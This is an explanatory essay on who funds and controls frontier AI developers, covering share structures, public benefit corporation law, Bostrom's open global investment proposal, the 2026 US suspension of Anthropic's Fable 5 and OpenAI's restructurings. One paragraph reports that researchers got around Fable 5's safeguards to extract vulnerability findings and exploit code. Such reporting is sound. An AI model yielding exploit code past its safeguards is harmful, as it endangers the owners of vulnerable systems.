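# Who should fund and steer frontier AI, and whether non-commercial investors could change its goals

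## How investors influence an AI company

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Outside China, a few companies build most of them: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, and SpaceX, the rocket company that merged with Elon Musk's AI firm xAI. Training and running these models takes vast amounts of computing hardware, and several of the companies rely on outsiders to pay for it. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it first sold shares to the public in June 2026 (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its own first public sale, and another $26 billion from suppliers and partners such as Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia.

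People disagree about who should fund frontier AI and direct how the money is used. The candidates include private investors, companies with a binding mission, philanthropists, governments acting alone or together, and cooperatives of users or workers. Several of these are non-commercial investors, whose main aim is something other than financial return. Their advocates hope they would steer a developer differently by changing what it builds, how its models behave, when it releases them and who gains. Funding alone does not secure these changes, which depend heavily on the rights investors receive in return.

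### Profits without votes, and votes without profits

An ordinary share combines cash-flow rights and control rights, which lawyers can separate. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to part of the company's profits and value. Control rights give the holder a say in how the company is run, mainly by voting for the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive and approve the largest decisions.

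Suppose an AI company has 100 shares that earn profits but have no votes. A pension fund holds 80 of them and the founders hold 20. The company then creates one more share, which has no claim on profits but elects all five directors, and gives it to a trust. Now the directors consider holding back a new model for six months of safety tests, which would reduce profit by $500 million. The fund would bear $400 million of that loss but has no say in the decision. The trust chose the directors who will decide, and it would lose no money if they delayed the model. This arrangement appeals to people who worry that companies will put profit ahead of caution. Its obvious danger is that the trust also loses no money if it chooses foolish directors.

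Real companies come close to this. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares, describes a Class T stock, held by an outside trust, that elects a majority of the directors but has no economic rights. Amazon and Google hold large blocks of Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the shares on public sale but no votes except where the law requires them.

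### Five ways to steer

Electing directors is the most complete form of influence, because directors also decide matters that nobody foresaw at the time of the investment. Under the usual voting rules, an investor with just over half of the votes can fill every seat up for election, while one with 30% may fill none. A minority investor who wants a board seat therefore has to negotiate a contractual right to one. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

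A veto is a narrower power. Its holder can block named decisions, such as a sale, a new issue of shares or a change to the charter (the company's founding document), but cannot make the company do anything. Microsoft had something close to a veto at OpenAI. Fortune's report on the two companies' October 2025 deal traced a restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise capital to their 2019 partnership. OpenAI's restructuring took nearly a year to negotiate, and Microsoft came out of it with 27% of the company and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. Much of a veto's value may come from what its holder can get in exchange for giving it up. A non-commercial investor could ask for something other than the equity or technology that a commercial investor would probably want.

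Investors can also promise a large sum and pay it in stages as the company meets set conditions. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by a company that deals in private shares, puts Amazon's total commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, part of it dependent on milestones. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Google had offered Anthropic a further $20 billion subject to conditions, and that $10 billion of this remained after Google bought shares in November. Neither account describes the conditions, which determine how the money would steer the company. A revenue target would push it towards sales, while a requirement to pass an outside safety test would push it towards safety. The method also stops working once the company has enough cash. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic before the public sale had raised any money.

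Investors and others can also influence a company through the courts, but a lawsuit needs a definite promise and someone with the right to sue over it. Shareholders can sue directors for breach of duty, a party to a contract can sue over its terms, and a state's attorney general can act to protect a charity's assets. Even the possibility of a lawsuit can be enough. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office held no shares in OpenAI, investigated the company's restructuring for a year and a half. Fortune reported that he chose not to oppose it in court after securing concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets.

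Refusing to invest puts pressure on a company only if it cannot raise the money elsewhere. Before SpaceX published its share-sale documents in May 2026, CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, joined two New York officials in objecting to half a dozen of the governance rules reported in the press. Fortune (2026) found every one of those rules in the published filing, and SpaceX raised its $75 billion three weeks later. Selling existing shares has even less direct effect, because the buyer pays the seller and the company's cash does not change. A falling share price can still hurt the company by reducing the value of employees' stock and the amount raised in the next share issue.

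An investor's threat to withdraw has more force when the investor also supplies something the company cannot do without. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the coming years, mostly for computing. It also reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers who bought through the big cloud companies' marketplaces. The prospectus warns investors that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first. So although Google and Amazon have no votes as shareholders, they still have power over Anthropic through its computing supply and its access to customers.

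### The legal forms

The methods an investor can use depend partly on the kind of organisation that receives the money. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the board, with one vote per share. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for stockholders and may serve workers or the public only as a means to that end. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, draw that standard from recent court decisions. The standard constrains directors less than its wording suggests, because courts rarely second-guess business judgments. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, acknowledge that safety-minded managers have significant leeway, but think that other norms and practices, some of them non-legal, still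 push managers towards profit.

A dual-class company issues shares with unequal votes, usually so that its founders can sell a claim on much of the profit while keeping control. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the public's Class A shares one vote each and the insiders' Class B shares ten, and Class B alone elects a majority of the board. Based on the share counts in the company's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B makes up 39% of the shares and has 87% of the votes. Big pension funds have fought such structures for years with little success. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter's data, which go back to 1980, also show that dual-class technology companies have outperformed similar stocks by some 19 percentage points in the three years after listing.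 This does not prove that unequal voting rights are good for investors, because the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on them.

A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out profits to private individuals. Its directors typically choose their own successors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see two drawbacks for AI: a nonprofit cannot sell equity, which is a large handicap in such an expensive industry, and outsiders cannot vote out a board that has strayed from its mission. However, a nonprofit can control a company that sells shares, as OpenAI's does.

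Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, is a purpose trust, meaning its trustees hold property for a stated aim rather than for named people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a negligent trustee. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its founding document or a court has to authorize someone else to sue.

State bodies, such as ministries, research agencies and publicly owned funds, answer to a government that appoints their heads, sets their budgets and can rewrite their mandates by law. This gives the government strong control over them, but its aims can change at the next election.

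### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit, but it doesn't set how much weight each should get. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, and its directors decide how much profit to give up for it.

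Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. For a company listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. With Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion, 2% would cost about $30 billion, whereas $2 million bought about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. A small charity could therefore buy enough shares to sue, and the provision does not distinguish between voting and non-voting shares.

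Winning such a lawsuit would be much harder. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, so those people cannot sue. Directors meet their duty to stockholders if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that read a worrying safety report, discussed it properly and released the model anyway would very likely have met that duty. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, but the board picks the standards, and the report can stay private unless the charter or bylaws require otherwise.

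In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing* that PBC directors who sell control of the company have no duty to get the highest price reasonably available. Directors of an ordinary corporation do have that duty, which lawyers call Revlon after a 1986 case. The suit concerned MPower Financing, a student lender and Delaware PBC that was running short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors accepted money from two existing lenders, on terms that let the pair raise their stake from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed the suit. Greco and Guarnera stress that the complaint was narrow: the shareholders conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for a better deal, not how it had balanced the other interests.

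The *Drakes Landing* ruling gives a mission-minded board real freedom to turn down money, which could matter if a rich buyer ever bids for a frontier developer. A profit-minded board gets nearly as much freedom to neglect the mission, because the legal protection for informed and disinterested decisions covers that choice too. McDonnell and Rozenshtein had argued two years earlier that a company can use the public benefit as a pretext and that the public benefit corporation form won't do much to stop it. Nothing in the ruling suggests they were wrong. Since Delaware loosened its rules in 2020, a company can also drop its public benefit purpose through an ordinary charter amendment, which by default needs approval from the board and a majority of the votes. Enforcing the mission is therefore left mostly to whoever elects the directors.

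### Three meanings of "goals"

The claim that a different investor would change an AI company's goals can mean at least three things: that the investor would change what the organisation pursues, such as growth, scientific discovery or caution; how it trains its models to behave, such as which requests they refuse and whether they flatter the user; or who receives the gains. An investor may change one of these without changing the others.

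Financial gains are the easiest to redirect. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Lichtenberg reports, and the company has put about 5% of its stock, in non-voting Class N shares, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Both steps change who receives the money, but not what Anthropic works on or how its model Claude answers a question. Redirecting gains can also strengthen the commercial motive. When OpenAI restructured, its chair, Bret Taylor, pointed out that the nonprofit's stake would grow in value as the company succeeded. A government that held shares for its citizens would have the same reason to want high profits.

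An investor needs control rights or some other leverage to change an AI company's goals. Model behaviour is harder to influence directly. Directors do not normally write training data, so an investor has to work through the executives who set the rules for a model and the researchers who train it to follow them. A new board could overhaul the company's strategy without changing those rules. A large customer with no stake in the company can also change model behaviour by paying for a model that acts differently.

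### Who supplies the money and who holds the votes

Outside investors do not have enough votes to choose the board at any of the five companies below. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits, and their founders keep control through shares with ten votes each. Musk has less than half of SpaceX's equity but more than 82% of its votes, according to Webull, an investment platform. The vote figure includes 1.3 billion shares that Musk can already vote but will fully own only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions. At Anthropic, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The vote figures for Google and Meta are from 2025, and the figure for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is from October 2025. The rest are from the second half of 2026, except for SpaceX's June share sale.

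| Company | Who supplies the money | Who holds the votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google (Alphabet) | Mainly its own profits, with public shareholders and lenders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin: just over half |
| Meta | Mainly its own profits, with public shareholders and lenders | Mark Zuckerberg: about 61% |
| xAI/SpaceX | Public shareholders ($75 billion in June 2026), Musk and other early investors | Elon Musk: more than 82% |
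| OpenAI | Private investors, among them Microsoft with 27% | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders; Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%), both without votes | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors; the founders' single share has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters |

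## The case for private investors, with limits set by law

According to one long-standing view of business, investors should supply money in the hope of profit, managers should earn it for them, and the public should steer companies through laws on what they may build and sell. For example, a regulator, rather than the shareholders, decides whether a drug company's pills are safe. On this view, little is lost because outside investors cannot choose the boards of the leading AI companies.

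### Why leave the steering to law

One argument for private investors is the amount of money frontier AI requires. Anthropic raised almost $118 billion in November 2026, and few charities own that much in total. A government could borrow such a sum, but it would have to justify spending it on AI rather than on hospitals or tax cuts, and taxpayers would bear the loss if the technology disappointed.

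The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument for keeping social aims out of management in a 1970 essay for the New York Times Magazine. He argued that an executive who gives up profit for a social aim, beyond what the law requires, is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or workers. He compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he thought was a job for people whom voters can remove. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who withholds a useful AI model because of a personal belief about what is good for humanity is using a power that voters did not grant.

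Michael Jensen, a finance scholar at Harvard, added in 2001 that a manager with several goals is hard to hold accountable. Nobody can maximise two things at once without a rule for trading one against the other. If a board tells a manager to pursue profit, safety and the national interest, almost any decision serves one of them, and the board cannot easily tell a manager who gave up profit for safety from one who achieved neither. Long-run company value is a single target, so the board can see when a manager misses it. Jensen's objection applies directly to the balancing that the law requires of a public benefit corporation's directors.

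Friedman wanted companies to pursue profit only within the law and ethical custom. Jensen accepted that maximising value goes wrong when a company can push costs onto outsiders, and left it to governments to correct that. Frontier AI could be an extreme case. If a criminal used a model to disable a power grid, the damage could far exceed the developer's worth, and its shareholders would lose at most what they had invested. So the argument for profit-seeking owners depends on how well the law constrains them.

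Law has one clear advantage over a well-meaning owner, which is that it can apply to every developer. If a foundation buys control of one developer and makes it test every new model for an extra three months, impatient customers can go to a competitor. A statute that requires the same extra testing of every developer puts none of them at a disadvantage, at least within the country that passes it.

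### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this division of labour into a detailed proposal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means roughly AI capable enough to transform the economy, work and national security. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes his model as an improved version of the status quo. Under it, one or more ordinary companies develop AGI, people and institutions worldwide can buy their shares, and governments set the rules.

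In his main example, AGI Corp lists its shares on a US stock exchange. It could be a standard corporation or a public benefit corporation. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign states can all invest, including states that the US regards as rivals, perhaps with a ceiling of 20% for any one country. All shares earn profits, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone may buy Class A. The company could reserve the other classes for citizens of countries that sign a framework for responsible AI, and give some of Class C to founders and other key parties.

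Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like votes as well as profits to spread widely. But with these numbers, the design could easily concentrate the votes. If the company issued 900 Class A shares, 90 Class B and 10 Class C, the Class C holders would own 1% of the company and have 85% of the votes.

Governments would keep most of their present powers. The US could forbid AGI Corp from releasing a product, halt its work on more advanced models until it met safety standards, or vet its technical staff to prevent espionage. Other countries could regulate what the company sells on their territory, and those that owned shares could vote them. The US would give up the option of taking the company over, singling it out for punitive taxes, or forcing foreigners to sell their shares.

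A promise of that kind needs backing, since a company on the verge of enormous profits would tempt any government. Bostrom suggests public pledges, statutes and treaties, and data centres spread over several countries. He also floats a technical device in which nine countries each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres run only while at least four of them keep sending approval. Stopping the company would then require six countries to withhold approval. The US seems unlikely to agree to this for a technology it considers vital to its defence.

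Bostrom's model can have one AGI company or several, and he doesn't favor either. Governments would help a single company by restricting competitors' access to chips or waiving antitrust law, and the company would have room to pause when its AI systems became dangerous. Competition among several companies would benefit customers, but if one declined to build something harmful, another might build it.

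### Why he prefers it to a state project

Bostrom compares his model with three alternatives: a national programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; an international laboratory like CERN, the particle-physics centre that European states run together; and a consortium like Intelsat, through which governments jointly owned communications satellites.

Bostrom's most striking argument about inclusiveness uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of people share something equally and the rest have none of it, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a nationalised project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which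 would make it slightly more equal than ownership of the nationalised project.

Bostrom's result depends heavily on the comparison he chose. The United States, the European Union and Japan together have about 11% of the world's people, so a project they shared equally would have a coefficient of 0.89, which is more equal than the stock market. The figures also apply better to money than to votes. If the roughly 18% of SpaceX's votes that Elon Musk does not hold were distributed like share ownership in general, the coefficient for votes there would be about 0.98, which is less equal than the nationalised project. Bostrom can fairly answer that citizens would not have equal influence over a secret national programme either. In Congress, only a handful of leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman learned of it after becoming president.

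Bostrom argues that owning shares gives people who could wreck an AGI project some reason not to. Rich and powerful shareholders have a reason to defend the company against seizure. Foreign governments that own shares gain if it succeeds, which might make them a little less eager to race or sabotage it. Bostrom concedes that shareholdings on today's scale would not persuade any rival to abandon its own programme, but he thinks they could matter more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was likely to end in catastrophe.

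The August 2025 version of the paper adds a legal argument for relying on shares rather than treaties. During the Second World War, the US promised Britain that cooperation on atomic energy would continue after victory, but Congress ended it in 1946. In US courts, a later act of Congress overrides even a ratified treaty. Bostrom argues that property is better protected because the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can also sue for that compensation. He acknowledges exceptions, such as the freezing of foreign assets under emergency laws. He says less about how a government can leave shareholders' property alone and still make it much less useful to them, for instance by forbidding the company to serve foreigners.

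The strongest argument for private investors is practical, and it gets stronger the sooner AGI arrives. States would need years to negotiate a treaty, find the money, recruit staff and secure a laboratory against spies from its own member countries, while the companies already exist. Since Bostrom wrote, SpaceX and Anthropic have both sold shares to the public, so anyone with a brokerage account and some savings can now own part of them. In that respect, the industry has moved towards his model without any government deciding that it should.

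### Who gains and who decides

Most of the world's people have no savings to invest. Bostrom grants this but asks what realistic alternative would give a farmer in a poor country more influence. He replies that governments, charities and religious bodies could buy shares for people who cannot, and that taxes on the company and its shareholders would pay for public services. His reply works better for some countries than for others because, as he notes, the home country would collect most of the company's tax.

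LessWrong, a forum whose members have long debated the risks of advanced AI, republished the paper, and Bostrom answered objections there. One commenter had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of adding to the risk of human extinction. The commenter read the model as approving a gigantic windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Anthropic was then planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion, and it is now valued at $1.5 trillion.

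Bostrom replied that people had invested their time and money under existing rules, which creates a presumption against confiscating the proceeds afterwards. Governments could still tax very large gains, and he gave the example of an extra ten percentage points on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP. No single Anthropic shareholder could reach the $1 trillion threshold at the company's present value. A government could choose a far lower threshold, although Bostrom said that rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation and so stop the model from working.

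Other commenters worried that shareholders rarely direct a large company, and that the people who do could use a very capable AI for themselves, even against the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials, university heads and charity executives abuse their positions too, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. He added that private development has an extra safeguard, because both the company and the government can stop a dangerous model, whereas in a state-run Manhattan Project only the government can.

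Bostrom also notes that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at America's biggest companies, and he compares this to citizens delegating power to elected representatives. The comparison is weak, since few savers choose a fund for how it votes. The fund managers' votes also hardly matter at companies where a founder holds a majority. That leaves the government's veto as the main check, and events in 2026 gave some idea of how it works.

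### How the US government steered two companies in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorise any compulsory licence.

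A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

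The trouble had started with researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that even much weaker ones could produce the same code. Anthropic is an interested party, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testers judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

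Anthropic changed the model anyway and trained a new classifier, which is a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often. On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos for some American organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research.

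OpenAI limited a release without any such order. It had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model to a small group of partners on June 26. The company said that this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. The government approved a wider launch in July.

So in 19 days, without using any shareholder votes, a government decided who could use two companies' models and when, and got one company to make its model refuse more requests. Few investors could change a model's behaviour so directly. The intervention also did not deter private investors. They had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and in November they paid a price that valued it at about 50% more, although Bove had written in July that the risk of another shutdown could hang over its planned share sale. Much else happened to Anthropic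 in those months, but a government can evidently interrupt a company's main product without cutting it off from the capital markets.

### Power without much law

It is unclear whether the law authorized this ban. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the ban's legal basis novel and uncertain. The Commerce Department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence that covers only certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it applied the ban to foreigners from every country.

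The department could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a competitor puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the replies, so that access gradually gives the technology away. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can, with effort, recover the original code from it.

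A commentary in Just Security predicted in June that courts would immediately block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. One company sued over the letter on June 23, but the government dropped the controls a week later, before the courts could act. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as an involuntary system of pre-approval, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it de facto licensing. The framework the June order called for was reportedly complete in early August, but the administration had still not published it in October. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reported that Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing for information about it.

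Secrecy matters here because a president could use the same power for other ends. In an August article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Conner imagined a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The administration already had a quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported the suspicion that the shutdown was part of that quarrel. Nobody has proved this, but it is difficult to rule out without published criteria.

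Friedman and Jensen could leave social aims to the state because they assumed it would act through public rules that bind every company. In June, the government instead sent a letter to one company and made a request to another. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process and the rules apply equally to all frontier developers.

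### Slow legislatures and interested companies

Congress could pass such a statute, but the statute would have to keep up with AI. Bostrom thinks no system relying entirely on ordinary regulation could do so if AI improved very quickly, and compares the attempt to running a military campaign by issuing regulatory codes. He would have officials work much more closely with the company, through regular meetings with a government task force, staff placed inside the firm or a permanent oversight board. That would let the government act faster, but it would also give officials more discretion, which was the problem in June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* suggests a compromise. Congress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but the executive would have to disclose the decision, courts could review it, and perhaps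 Congress could reverse it. Such a law need not anticipate every new danger, so it is less likely to be out of date when it passes.

National law also does not apply abroad. Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that found the same software flaws as Fable in Anthropic's tests, but the order to Anthropic did not cover it. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate them.

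Lobbying is a deeper problem, because it follows from the motive this view recommends. A manager who aims only to increase the company's value has good reason to fight a safety rule whenever fighting it costs less than obeying it. Friedman's appeal to ethical custom is a weak defence against this. Bostrom counts lobbying among the protections for investors, noting that defence contractors have kept their independence by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important political districts.

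Bostrom's proposal to spread shares widely could make this worse. If a strict safety law cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, a pension fund with $10 billion invested in them would lose $1 billion, and its members could vote against politicians who supported the law. One of the LessWrong commenters made the same point about individuals, warning that people who invest in a leading developer have a large financial reason not to press for regulation that would hurt it. Bostrom wants shareholders to resist confiscation, but the same financial interest would lead them to resist other expensive rules. So even someone who wants only the law to steer AI companies has a reason to care who owns them, because an owner who could accept lower profits would have less reason to fight the law.

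## A company controlled by a charity: OpenAI

OpenAI's founders tried to create an owner of that kind. In December 2015 they announced a nonprofit lab that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, with no shareholders expecting a return. They worried about any one person or for-profit company controlling the technology, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million over several years.

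The case for charitable control starts with the amount of money AGI could make. If AGI did much of the world's work, its owners could collect a large part of the world's income, and investors who expected that income would push to develop it quickly. A charity's directors owe their duty to its stated purpose, so they can turn down profit or hold back a dangerous system without cheating anyone. OpenAI states in its charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

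*Public Good or Private Gain?*, by the law professor Lévesque (2026), compares that promise with similar ones from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Lévesque concludes that all three companies settle conflicts in favour of their financial interests, whatever their legal structure, because AI is so expensive that they have to keep raising money. OpenAI has changed its structure twice because it needed to raise money.

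### The capped-profit company

By 2017 the founders had decided they could not attract enough money or researchers as a pure charity. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. The next year the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give them to staff, while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge.

The subsidiary capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and later ones were to get lower multiples. If one of the first investors put in $10 million and their share of the profits came to $3 billion, they would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap would have cost the first investors nothing unless OpenAI became enormously valuable. But the founders had that outcome in mind, and in that case most of the gains would have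 gone to the charity.

OpenAI also let only a minority of the nonprofit's directors hold stakes in the company, and it barred those directors from votes where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 but got no vote on who sat on the board. On paper, the arrangement gave the charity investors' money, full control and the profits above the cap.

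### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. They said that he had not been consistently candid with them and gave almost no further explanation. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

Microsoft could not overrule the board, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many had financial interests as well as loyalties, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days of removing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

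The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody had outvoted them or beaten them in court. But OpenAI's value depended mostly on its staff, who could resign. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to much of its technology, so the staff could have carried on similar work there. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of the charity but had few researchers left.

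It is harder to say whether the episode shows commercial interests overriding caution. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said six months later that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had caused the removal. A board with a documented safety reason and a successor whom the staff respected might have fared better. The campaign group Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit since at least that month.

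### The bargain of October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review that October and hired an investment bank to help judge whether the terms were fair to the charity. Under Delaware law her office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are all of humanity. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

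The recapitalisation turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary equity. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its share has since shrunk. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and if it issued new shares for all of that money, the Foundation now owns around 22%, worth about $190 billion.

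Whether the Foundation got a good price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to simplify, that investors and staff had been entitled to the first $1 trillion of the company's value and the nonprofit to everything above that. If OpenAI ended up worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms, against $1.3 trillion for a 26% stake. If OpenAI were worth $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, and the stake would be worth $208 billion. So the Foundation gave up much of the gain from extreme success, which the cap was meant to capture, in return for a large sum if OpenAI does less well. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would restore some of what it gave up.

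The new structure suits ordinary investors much better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Altman said on the day of the announcement that a stock market listing was the most likely path, given how much capital the company would need. The deal also changed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, which had mattered so much in 2023. According to Fortune, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, but OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

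In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, judged the outcome contrary to the charity's mission but a substantial improvement on the company's first plan. It gave most weight to what the attorneys general had obtained on safety.

### How the Foundation's control works

The Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds this stock, and only the Foundation's board can give it up. The Foundation can also remove directors, although the wording doesn't make that power exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create new shares that vote on directors,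 with an exception for stock issued in acquisitions. OpenAI can therefore keep selling equity without giving investors control of the board, even if the Foundation's share of the profits becomes very small.

Under the most unusual provision, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, whereas directors of other public benefit corporations have to balance their mission against shareholders' financial interests. For example, tests might show that a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers, and that fixing it would take two months and cost $3 billion in sales. OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore the lost sales, which another company's directors could weigh.

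In practice, directors could still justify commercial decisions by appealing to the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director might sincerely believe that the world is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful developers, and that it needs the $3 billion to do so. It is also unclear which decisions count as safety and security. Holding back a dangerous model surely does, but giving safety researchers less computing power or signing a military contract might not, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation.

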